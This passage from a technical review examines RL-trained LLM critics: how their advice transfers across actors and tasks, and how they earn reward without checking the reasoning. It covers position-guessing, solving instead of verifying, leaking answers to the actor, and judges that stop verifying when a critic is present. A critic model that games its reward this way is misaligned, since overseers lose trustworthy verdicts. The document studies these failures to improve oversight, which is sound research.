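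| The critic's habit | Weak actor: 80% wrong method, 20% slips | Improved actor: 30% wrong method, 70% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Always advises a rewrite | 17% | 9.5% |
| Always advises checking the edges | 12% | 29.5% |
| Diagnoses each program correctly | 24% | 34% |

A critic trained with the weak actor can earn a decent reward by learning to recommend rewrites. Once the actor improves, recommending rewrites becomes the worst of the three strategies, while diagnosing the fault remains useful. Poor transfer to a new actor is therefore weak evidence that the critic has learned general advice suited to the old actor.

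The actor also changes constantly when it is being trained. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ECHO, a system that trains the critic and the actor together. The actor attempts a task, and the environment scores the attempt. The critic reads both the attempt and the score, then writes eight critiques. For each critique, the actor restarts the task with the advice added to its instructions. GRPO then updates the actor based on the new scores and the critic based on how much they improved on the first attempt's score.

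If $s_0$ is the first score and $s_1$ the score after the critique, both between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is

$$r = \ln\frac{1.1 - s_0}{1.1 - s_1}$$

Improving from 0.1 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, while improving from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Li and colleagues want the critic to keep looking for the last flaws in nearly perfect work. GRPO weakens part of this effect because subtracting the group's average removes $s_0$, as it does for the improvement reward in Critique-RL. The curve still changes how critiques within a group compare. If three critiques lead to scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a plain reward would space them equally, but the curve makes the second gap more than twice the first, which favors the critique that led to a perfect result. Replacing the curve with the plain difference in scores lowered performance by 3.3 points on an online shopping task and 4.3 on simulated science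 experiments.

Li and colleagues compared ECHO with training the actor alone and with a version of ECHO with a frozen critic. The scores are for Qwen3-4B in four simulated environments.

| Training | WebShop (shopping) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | SciWorld (experiments) | DeepSearch (research questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Actor with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
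| Actor and critic together | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

Freezing the critic lowered performance by about eight points on average, and in two environments the frozen critic did worse than no critic. Li and colleagues attribute this to the critic becoming outdated. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late training, the common causes of failure changed. But if the frozen critic was simply the starting model, as the setup implies, it never learned to give good advice and may have been poor from the beginning. Training the critic normally until halfway through, then freezing it and continuing to train the actor, would separate the two explanations. The WebShop training curves offer some support for Li and colleagues' explanation, since the frozen version does well early and falls behind later.

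### Guided revision against a fresh start

ECHO also includes a comparison that CTRL lacks. At three points in training, Li and colleagues let the actor attempt each task eight more times, either with critiques or without them. The actor starts over in both cases, so the comparison separates the effect of the critiques from the benefit of a new attempt. The table shows the average change from the first attempt, in points.

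| Stage of training | WebShop: fresh attempt | WebShop: with critique | SciWorld: fresh attempt | SciWorld: with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +0.8 | +6.5 | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| Middle | +0.6 | +5.4 | +0.4 | +3.7 |
| Late | +0.2 | +7.5 | +0.3 | +3.8 |

The fresh attempts barely changed the average, as expected when the same actor tries again, so nearly all of the gain comes from the content of the critique. The advice was at least as useful late in training as early on, and it became more specific. By Gemini's classification, the share of critiques that identify a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42% on WebShop and from 10% to 47% on SciWorld. The actor also got better at following advice, addressing the problem named in the critique about 75% of the time early in training and at least 90% late in training.

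However, the critic sees the official score and the scoring rules, while the actor making a fresh attempt sees neither, so some of the benefit may come from passing on that information. Giving the actor a fixed message with the score and the rules, instead of a critique, would show how much. Because the critic is given the score, it also doesn't have to judge whether an attempt failed, so this setup doesn't test its verdicts on unscored work.

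### Advisors trained on task outcomes

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to advise an agent partway through a task, before there is a finished solution to revise. During training, the system, Caddie, stops the agent at a random step and has the critic write 16 critiques of the work so far. The agent continues from that same point separately with each critique. Each critique's reward is the agent's final result, so training needs no step labels or example critiques. In use, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

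The critic is a Qwen3-4B model trained with another copy of Qwen3-4B as the agent. The main task is MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. The table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly when it could search a supplied collection of 20 passages.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Kimi K3 critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
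| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

The critic added 9 to 13 points for three agents it had never worked with, all larger than itself, while untrained critics often made the two stronger agents worse. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that useful advice can transfer to new agents. The critic still helped its training partner about twice as much, by 25 points. With Wikipedia search instead of supplied passages, a separately trained critic added 10.8 points for its partner but only 0.8 points for two of the new agents and 6.2 for Kimi K3.

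The Kimi K3 result is less striking than it looks, for two reasons. First, Kimi K3 is one of the largest open models, yet without the critic's help it scored below Qwen3.8-27B. Something other than reasoning ability probably held it back, perhaps the limit of 8,192 tokens on the whole task. If so, advice on finishing within the limit would help a great deal without correcting any reasoning. Second, the critic may supply answers. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on simple one-step tasks, the critic's best strategy is to solve the problem and tell the agent what to write. On MuSiQue, the passages the agent has already retrieved may contain enough for the critic to do the same, and the success rate doesn't separate this from good advice.

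They also trained an agent on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, froze it, and trained a new critic for it. The critic raised the agent's success rate from 49.7% to 63.6%. Stronger agents can therefore still benefit from advice, at least from a critic trained on their own remaining mistakes. The result doesn't show that a critic trained with the weaker agent would have done as well.

### From document questions to customer service

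Polezhaev and colleagues tested the MuSiQue critics, without further training, on three other tasks. DeepDive requires web search, so it resembles the training task. The other two come from τ³, a benchmark in which an agent talks to customers of a shop or an airline and changes their orders or bookings under company rules. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.8-27B, an agent that was also new to the critics.

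| Critic | DeepDive (64 tasks) | Retail (40 tasks) | Airline (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 50.3 | 74.4 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 46.1 | 53.8 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 41.8 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Trained with supplied passages | 44.5 | 59.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with Wikipedia search | 49.8 | 58.1 | 78.1 |

The shop results are encouraging. The agent scored about eight points higher with the trained critic than with no critic, and four or five points higher than with the untrained one. The airline gain of 3.7 points amounts to less than one task. The paper's error margins come from repeating the same tasks eight times, so they don't include the uncertainty from choosing only 20 tasks. On DeepDive, the task closest to the training data, the critic trained with supplied passages lowered the agent's score by 4.3 points, so similarity between tasks doesn't guarantee that advice will transfer.

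### From mathematics to code and science

RefCritic trained only on mathematics, and *RefCritic* tests it on code from LiveCodeBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table gives the percentage solved after one revision and, for GPQA, the result of a vote among 16 answers after the critic has removed those it judges wrong. (The paper's own table appears to swap the names of the two critics. The pairing here follows its text.)

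| Actor and critic | LiveCodeBench, revised | GPQA, revised | GPQA, filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no critic | 18.9 | 19.5 | 23.3 |
| Untrained critic | 20.9 | 19.5 | 22.7 |
| Verdict reward | 21.8 | 18.9 | 24.0 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 22.9 | 20.0 | 24.3 |
| Reasoning model, no critic | 51.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Untrained critic | 52.4 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| Verdict reward | 53.6 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
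| Verdict reward, then both | 54.1 | 59.3 | 65.1 |

On code, the trained critics gave scores 4.0 and 3.1 points higher than using no critic, while untrained critics gave gains of 2.0 and 1.4. Training the critics on mathematics therefore added about two points in each case. Some transfer is unsurprising, since tracing a program and checking a calculation have a lot in common.

On GPQA, revision hardly improved the scores. The filtered vote helped more with the reasoning model, where the score rose from 61.6% to 65.1%, and a critic trained only on verdicts already reached 64.6%. The ability to recognise a wrong answer seems to have transferred better than the ability to explain how to fix it. Qwen2.5-14B's GPQA scores are harder to interpret because it scores 19.5% alone, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its answers may have failed for reasons such as format.

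Xie and colleagues tested CTRL in the opposite direction, from code to general questions. They used JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The critic must choose the better answer in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. CTRL scored 64.3%, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did especially well on code. Xie and colleagues describe this as generalisation beyond the training field, but to support that they need the score of the same 32B model before critic training, because a capable model can choose between two answers without having learned anything from CTRL. Choosing between two answers is also easier than judging one alone, and it doesn't require the critic to say where the worse answer went wrong.

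### Whether the ability to locate errors transfers

ProcessBench provides better evidence on whether critics can locate faulty steps, though only for new actors within mathematics. RefCritic learned from its own actor's solutions, whereas ProcessBench contains solutions by twelve models. *RefCritic* reports that the Qwen-based critic improved by 17 to 20 F1 points on each of the four problem sources, which range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. The critic built on the reasoning model improved by 6 to 10 points. Such even gains suggest that RefCritic learned something more general than one actor's habits. However, its training set of about 120,000 mathematics problems with numerical or similar answers probably covers much the same kinds of problem as the benchmark.

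Scout's test in a new field is BixBench, a benchmark in which agents analyse biological data. Scout trained on software and terminal runs, and its makers held back all the BixBench runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* states that Scout still locates mistakes there but, as with its other location claims, gives no score. The only published figure for Scout in this field is its three-point gain in best-of-N selection, which doesn't test location.

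Scout would have to beat the general models' scores. On the biology runs that contain a mistake, GPT-5.5 names the exact first mistake in 63.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 57.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 39.5%. These scores are much higher than on software, where none exceeds 27%. The models are also better at noticing that a run went wrong. GPT-5.5 has an F1 of 80.0, compared with 54.3 for calling every run faulty.

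The biology runs are much shorter, however. The faulty ones have a median of 9.5 steps, and half of the first mistakes come within the first few steps. A judge has far fewer steps to choose from, so the higher scores don't mean that biology is easier to judge. The judges get within three steps of the mistake about 80% of the time, but this is weak evidence of skill when a run has only about ten steps.

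The biology set also has only 38 faulty runs, alongside 64 correct ones. Each faulty run accounts for 2.6 percentage points of the score for locating mistakes, and a judge that finds 60% of them has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points. Even if Scout's scores were published, it would need a large lead over GPT-5.5 on this set to show that its skill at locating mistakes had carried over to biology.

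## Whether the critic checks the reasoning or only matches the reward

A critic can score well on verdicts, step numbers and revisions without following the solution's argument. If it does check the reasoning, it should name a real fault, give a valid reason, and change its verdict when someone repairs the fault.

A hypothetical solution computes 12 × 15 in three steps. Step 1 gives 10 × 15 = 150, step 2 gives 2 × 15 = 40, and step 3 adds the two results and gets 180. The final answer is right because the error in step 3 cancels the error in step 2. A critic that checks the steps flags step 2 and explains that 2 × 15 is 30. If someone changes the 40 to 30, it approves the solution. A critic that only computes 12 × 15 and compares answers approves both versions.

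### What each reward lets through

| Reward | Ways to earn it without checking the steps |
|---|---|
| Location reward | Name the step where errors usually fall, or the one that looks hardest |
| Verdict reward | Solve the problem and compare answers, or guess from how hard the problem looks |
| Revision reward | Write out the answer for the actor, or prompt it to start again |

All three also give full reward to a critique that gets the right result through bad reasoning.

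Some verdict rewards can penalise a critic for checking the reasoning. Xi and colleagues take Critique-RL's verdict labels from the answer key, so the 12 × 15 solution counts as right, and a critic that rejects it because of step 2 gets no reward. However, Critique-RL's critics judge the steps and the answer separately, so a critic could still flag step 2, call the answer right and get the reward. *Critique to Verify* (2025), a paper on verifiers trained by reinforcement learning, includes a similar prompt that asks for a numbered analysis of the solution, then defines the verdict by whether the final boxed answer is correct.

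A rising reward doesn't show which kind of critic is developing. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with a fixed rule that sometimes rewards wrong outputs. Applied to critics, let p be the share of critiques that earn the reward and q the share of those that are unsound. Sound, rewarded critiques then make up p(1 − q) of the total. With dots for rates of change, this share falls whenever

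$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

Suppose the share of critiques that earn the reward rises from 50% to 70%, while the share of those rewarded critiques that are unsound rises from 10% to 40%. The average reward goes up by 20 points, but the share of all critiques that are both rewarded and sound falls from 45% to 42%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone, even if it includes every output, reward and gradient. The reward rule gives the same reward to sound and unsound outputs, so training would have produced the same record if every rewarded output had been sound. An alarm computed from that record would go off equally often whether or not the rewarded outputs were all sound. Someone has to supply outside information about which outputs are correct, for example by auditing a sample. In an experiment with a language model, they saw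 reward rise while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some outputs reversed the trend.

### How much a right step number proves

A critic that guesses is less likely to get the first-error index right than the verdict. The verdict has two possible values, while the index for a ten-step solution has eleven, one for each step and one for "no error".

| What the critic reports | How it guesses | Score on faulty solutions | Share of its successes that are guesses |
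|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Right or wrong with equal chance | 70% | 43% |
| Index | Any of the ten steps with equal chance | 46% | 13% |
| Index | Always step 4, where 25% of first errors fall | 55% | 27% |

The last row shows how a position habit weakens the argument for the index. A critic can also use other cues to improve its guesses. If only two steps contain calculations and the critic picks one of them, it will be right half the time. Its index score then rises to 70%, and a right index is no better evidence that it checked the reasoning than a right verdict is.

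DeepCritic probably doesn't get most of its accuracy from guessing where errors occur based on a step's position. On ProcessBench's MATH problems, it identifies the first wrong step in 64.3% of faulty solutions and approves 84.2% of correct ones. Position alone doesn't distinguish faulty solutions from correct ones, and guessing by position would reach 64.3% only if nearly two thirds of first errors came at a predictable step. Such guessing could still add several points. Yang and colleagues plot how often each step is the first error in their training data, but they don't report what a critic would score by guessing from that distribution, though this baseline would take very little computation.

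### When solving the problem counts as checking

Recomputing is a normal part of checking. A critic that multiplies 2 by 15 again is testing step 2, and one that shows that an identity fails at θ = 30° has found a counterexample. Solving the whole problem also gives useful evidence, because if the critic's answer differs from the solution's, at least one of them is wrong.

A critic that solves the problem itself isn't checking the reasoning if it only compares answers and doesn't examine the steps. If the answers match, it misses errors like the one in step 2. If they differ, it still hasn't identified the faulty step, and its own answer may be wrong. This method also requires a critic that can solve the problem, which limits its use for scalable oversight.

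Yang and colleagues illustrate DeepCritic with a problem that asks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. While discussing step 3, the critic accepts the solution's false rule for multiplying remainders. It then computes 2⁸ directly and finds that the remainder is 1, not 3. It still has to pick a faulty step, and it picks step 4 for concluding that the remainder is 3, although the solution draws that conclusion in step 5. The verdict is right, but the critic seems to have reached it by solving the problem rather than by checking the reasoning, and its explanation of step 4 seems to be an attempt to fit the verdict.

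*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) shows how well a critic can judge answers by solving the problem itself, without checking any reasoning. Its answer-only critic sees just a geometry problem and a proposed answer. With GPT-5.4 as the critic, the pairwise win rate was 78.4%. Its confident rejections were also right 78.4% of the time, so more than a fifth of them were rejections of correct answers. (The paper describes this as rejecting a fifth of correct answers, which is a different quantity.) A critic that did see the reasoning labelled it reliably, but this helped little in choosing between answers, because almost all of the reasoning was invalid, whether the answer was right or wrong. A critic that only compared answers would therefore approve much invalid reasoning in that setting.

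A model can also be good at checking answers to questions it usually gets wrong. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, as judged by GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the verdicts in 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's critiques. This is encouraging for the idea that weak critics can check strong actors. The agreement rate needs to be broken down by verdict, though, because a critic can reach high agreement without examining the answers if it always gives the more common verdict.

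### Leaked answers in DeepCritic's revision experiment

When a critique gives the actor the right answer, the critic seems good at giving feedback because it can solve the problem. Yang and colleagues encountered this answer leakage when they tested whether DeepCritic's critiques help actors revise.

Two actors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, attempted the 500 problems in MATH-500. A critic read each solution, and the actor rewrote the ones the critic rejected. The table gives percentages of all problems.

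| Critic | 7B actor: solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | 72B actor: solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | – | – | 77.0 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 76.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepCritic | 77.2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 82.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 80.0 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 83.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 |

Training the critic turned a small loss into a gain for both actors, and a 7B critic helped an actor ten times its size. The reasoning model in the last row helped even more, but often by leaking the correct answer. Although it was instructed to stop at the first wrong step and not to give a final answer, it frequently continued to the end of the solution and wrote the answer out. Yang and colleagues therefore list its results separately.

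The number of repairs fits their explanation. The reasoning model's critiques led to 36 repairs with the small actor and 37 with the large one. Similar numbers make sense if the actor only has to copy an answer, since that takes little ability. With DeepCritic, the number rose from 23 with the small actor to 35 with the large one, which suggests that the actor had to work out more of the solution itself. The small actor repaired 18% of its wrong solutions and the large one 30%, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two actors fail on different problems.

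DeepCritic can also leak answers. Its critique of the 2⁸ solution gives the correct remainder, which an actor could copy. DeepCritic stops at the first step it rejects, which should often end the critique before the answer appears, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often their own critic reveals the answer.

They also tested the actors on 60 AIME problems, where the gains with DeepCritic and the reasoning model were two to five problems. The experiment had no control in which the actor revised without a critique. The untrained critic is a partial substitute, since its feedback also led to a second attempt and the results got worse. But it rejected different solutions, and a bad critique can do more harm than no critique.

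### An audit of 600 successful critiques

Xi and colleagues randomly sampled 600 Critique-RL critiques that had led the actor from a wrong answer to a right one, and had GPT-4o rate them with the correct answers and solutions as references. By GPT-4o's ratings, 96.2% of the critiques gave the right verdict and 93.3% were high quality.

The audit sampled only critiques that had led to a repair, so it can't show how often the critic's critiques are sound in general. Suppose half of its critiques of wrong solutions are sound, and that a sound critique leads to a repair 40% of the time and an unsound one 4% of the time. Out of 1,000 critiques, 200 sound and 20 unsound ones would lead to repairs. An audit of those 220 would find 91% sound, although only 50% of all the critiques are.

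The sample also leaves out critiques of correct solutions, so it contains no false alarms. Without a matching audit of the critic before reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether training improved its explanations.

All the solutions in the sample were wrong, so in the 3.8% of cases with wrong verdicts, the critic approved a wrong solution. The actor fixed its answer anyway in about 23 cases, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the critic found the fault. The results on TheoremQA show this on a larger scale. The reasoning actor gained almost as much there from critics that approved nearly every solution as it did from Critique-RL's.

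Using GPT-4o as the only rater is a smaller concern, because the reference solutions made the critiques much easier to rate. But Xi and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings, and they don't define "high quality". The rating would be more useful if it required a critique to name the faulty step and give the right reason.

### Scores that depend on the reason

Kong and colleagues score critics in roughly this way in AdvancedMathBench. Experts marked the first fatal error in each of 888 proofs written by language models and listed any smaller, repairable errors that came before it. A critic matches an expert's finding only if it names the same step, gives essentially the same reason, and makes a claim that the text of the proof supports.

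The scoring still gives partial credit for a right verdict with the wrong reason:

- 1 for accepting a correct proof, or for finding all the relevant errors in a flawed one without significant false claims
- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones or adding minor false claims
- 0.5 for rejecting a flawed proof without finding its fatal error
- 0 for the wrong verdict

(For flawed proofs with only repairable errors, the middle scores depend on how many of them the critic finds.)

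The table compares scores for verdicts alone with scores that take the reasons into account. All the models in the table are general models with no special training as critics.

| Model | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected, verdict only | Flawed proofs, reasons included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
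| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Across all eleven models tested, counting the reasons as well as the verdict lowers the average score on flawed proofs by 12.3 points. Because the scoring gives partial credit, this drop is not the share of flawed proofs that models reject for the wrong reason. On average, a correct rejection lost about a fifth of its credit. The share of correct rejections that missed the fatal error could be anywhere from zero, if the whole loss came from the milder failings that score 0.75, to about 43%, if it all came from missing the fatal error.

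The same calculation gives a tighter limit for some models. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few flawed proofs, but at most about 15% of those rejections can have scored only 0.5. For GPT-5.5 the limit is about 50%. A model that rejects more proofs may be doing so on weaker grounds, and the verdict score would not show this.

Skill at writing proofs only partly carries over to checking them. On 31 problems the benchmark uses for both tasks, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer correct ones (−0.49). Claude Opus 4.8 wrote valid proofs for 59% of the undergraduate problems, more than any model except GPT-5.5, yet it missed most of the flawed proofs in the table.

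AdvancedMathBench can't yet show whether trained critics check the reasoning, because Kong and colleagues scored only the verdicts when they compared their own critics trained with and without a reward for the explanation. The explanation reward also uses the scale above. Early in training, when most critiques approve a flawed proof, a critique that rejects it for the wrong reason gets 0.5 while the rest of its group get 0, so GRPO reinforces it. GRPO discourages such critiques only once most of the group give the right reason.

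### Accurate verdicts without checking

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks directly at how models reach their verdicts. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its answer. A critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model then judges the answer. The models are general ones following prompts, and none was trained as a critic, so the results show what can happen when a model judges but not how reinforcement learning affects critics.

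They sorted the reasoning behind the verdicts into four kinds:

- Verification: the model does work of its own, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample.
- Shortcut: it repeats or defers to someone else's claim.
- Frame inheritance: it tests the answer against the solver's interpretation and not against the problem itself.
- Rationalisation: it constructs an explanation for a wrong verdict.

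Solving the problem independently and comparing answers counts as verification, so these categories don't separate checking the steps from solving.

The clearest result comes from gpt-oss-20b judging programs written by gpt-oss-120b. Without a critic, 18.1% of its verdicts were wrong, and it had done some verification in 82% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed. With a critic in the discussion, the error rate was almost the same, at 16.9%, but the share with verification fell to 31%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed that the judge had mostly stopped checking. With stronger pairs of models, judges did some verification in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, both with and without a critic.

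A failure can look convincing. In one example, a program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge produced a neat table of test cases, in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

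Critics made similar mistakes. One traced a correct program but skipped a line that updated a counter, so it concluded that the program failed. When the solver pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. A detailed trace therefore doesn't guarantee that a critic has followed the code.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between them. Claude Opus assigned the labels, and Elasky and colleagues didn't measure how often it agreed with human reviewers. For the programming tasks, Claude Opus reviewed only about 20 transcripts for each kind of right or wrong verdict.

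### Tests that separate checking from shortcuts

A good test changes one thing that affects either a critic that checks the reasoning or a critic that uses a shortcut, but not both.

| Test | Critic that checks | Critic with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Plant an error in a sound solution, then repair it | Names the planted error, then approves the repaired version | Tends to give both versions the same verdict |
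| Add harmless steps before the error | The index moves with the error | Keeps naming the usual position |
| Use right answers reached by wrong steps | Names the wrong step | Approves, because the answers match |
| Give the actor a critique of a different solution | Most of the gain disappears | Much of the gain may remain |
| Ask the actor to revise with no critique | Most of the gain disappears | Much of the gain may remain |

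Planting and repairing errors gives the most direct evidence. If a critic responds only to how the problem looks, it will flag the faulty and repaired versions equally often, so the share of errors it catches and the share of repaired versions it approves will add up to 100%. If it instead catches 70% of the errors and approves 70% of the repaired versions, the total is 140%, and its verdict must have changed in the right direction for at least 40% of the pairs. DeepCritic's two rates on MATH add up to 148%, but the faulty and correct solutions it was tested on aren't matched pairs. The faulty ones may belong to harder problems or look clumsier, and the critic could be using those differences. The repairs should also leave the final answer unchanged, as in the 12 × 15 example, or a critic could pass by comparing answers.

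CriticGPT's results show that critics can learn to find planted faults, but no one has tested whether trained critics drop their objections once the faults are repaired.

Kong and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing whether a critic accepts a flawed proof once it has been repaired. After they trained their critic on more expert-labelled proofs, most of them flawed, it accepted only 56.8% of correct proofs. They then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data. Acceptance of correct proofs rose to 81.4%, while rejection of flawed ones fell only from 79.8% to 77.0%. The critic had evidently been rejecting many proofs for something other than a real fault, and training on repaired proofs helped correct this. However, the test proofs weren't matched pairs of flawed and repaired versions, so the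 result doesn't show how often a repair changes the verdict.

ProcessBench already contains many solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, especially to olympiad problems, and several of the trained critics have ProcessBench scores. But Yang and colleagues report DeepCritic's accuracy on all faulty solutions together, which mixes these cases with solutions where the critic could infer an error from the wrong answer. Scoring the two groups separately would need no new training or labels.

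Kim and colleagues ran both actor tests on their critic for writing tasks, and most of the gain disappeared in both. ECHO's comparison with fresh attempts suggests a similar result for agents, though its critic sees the official score. The DeepCritic and Critique-RL papers report neither test.

A critic that leaks answers could still pass the actor tests, because a leaked answer also helps only with the problem it belongs to. To control for this in a mathematics critic, researchers would need to delete every statement of the final answer from its critiques and let the actor revise again. For DeepCritic, they could edit the critiques that Yang and colleagues have already generated and rerun the two actors on the solutions DeepCritic rejected. If the 72B actor still reached about 82%, leaked answers would account for little of the gain.

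A critic's explanations need to be tested separately from its verdicts, because a correct verdict can come with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Rahman and colleagues list this among the common errors of models that check solutions. In experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues, rewarding only the verdict usually made this kind of error more common. Their models compared whole answers, however, so the results may not apply to critics that look for a faulty step.
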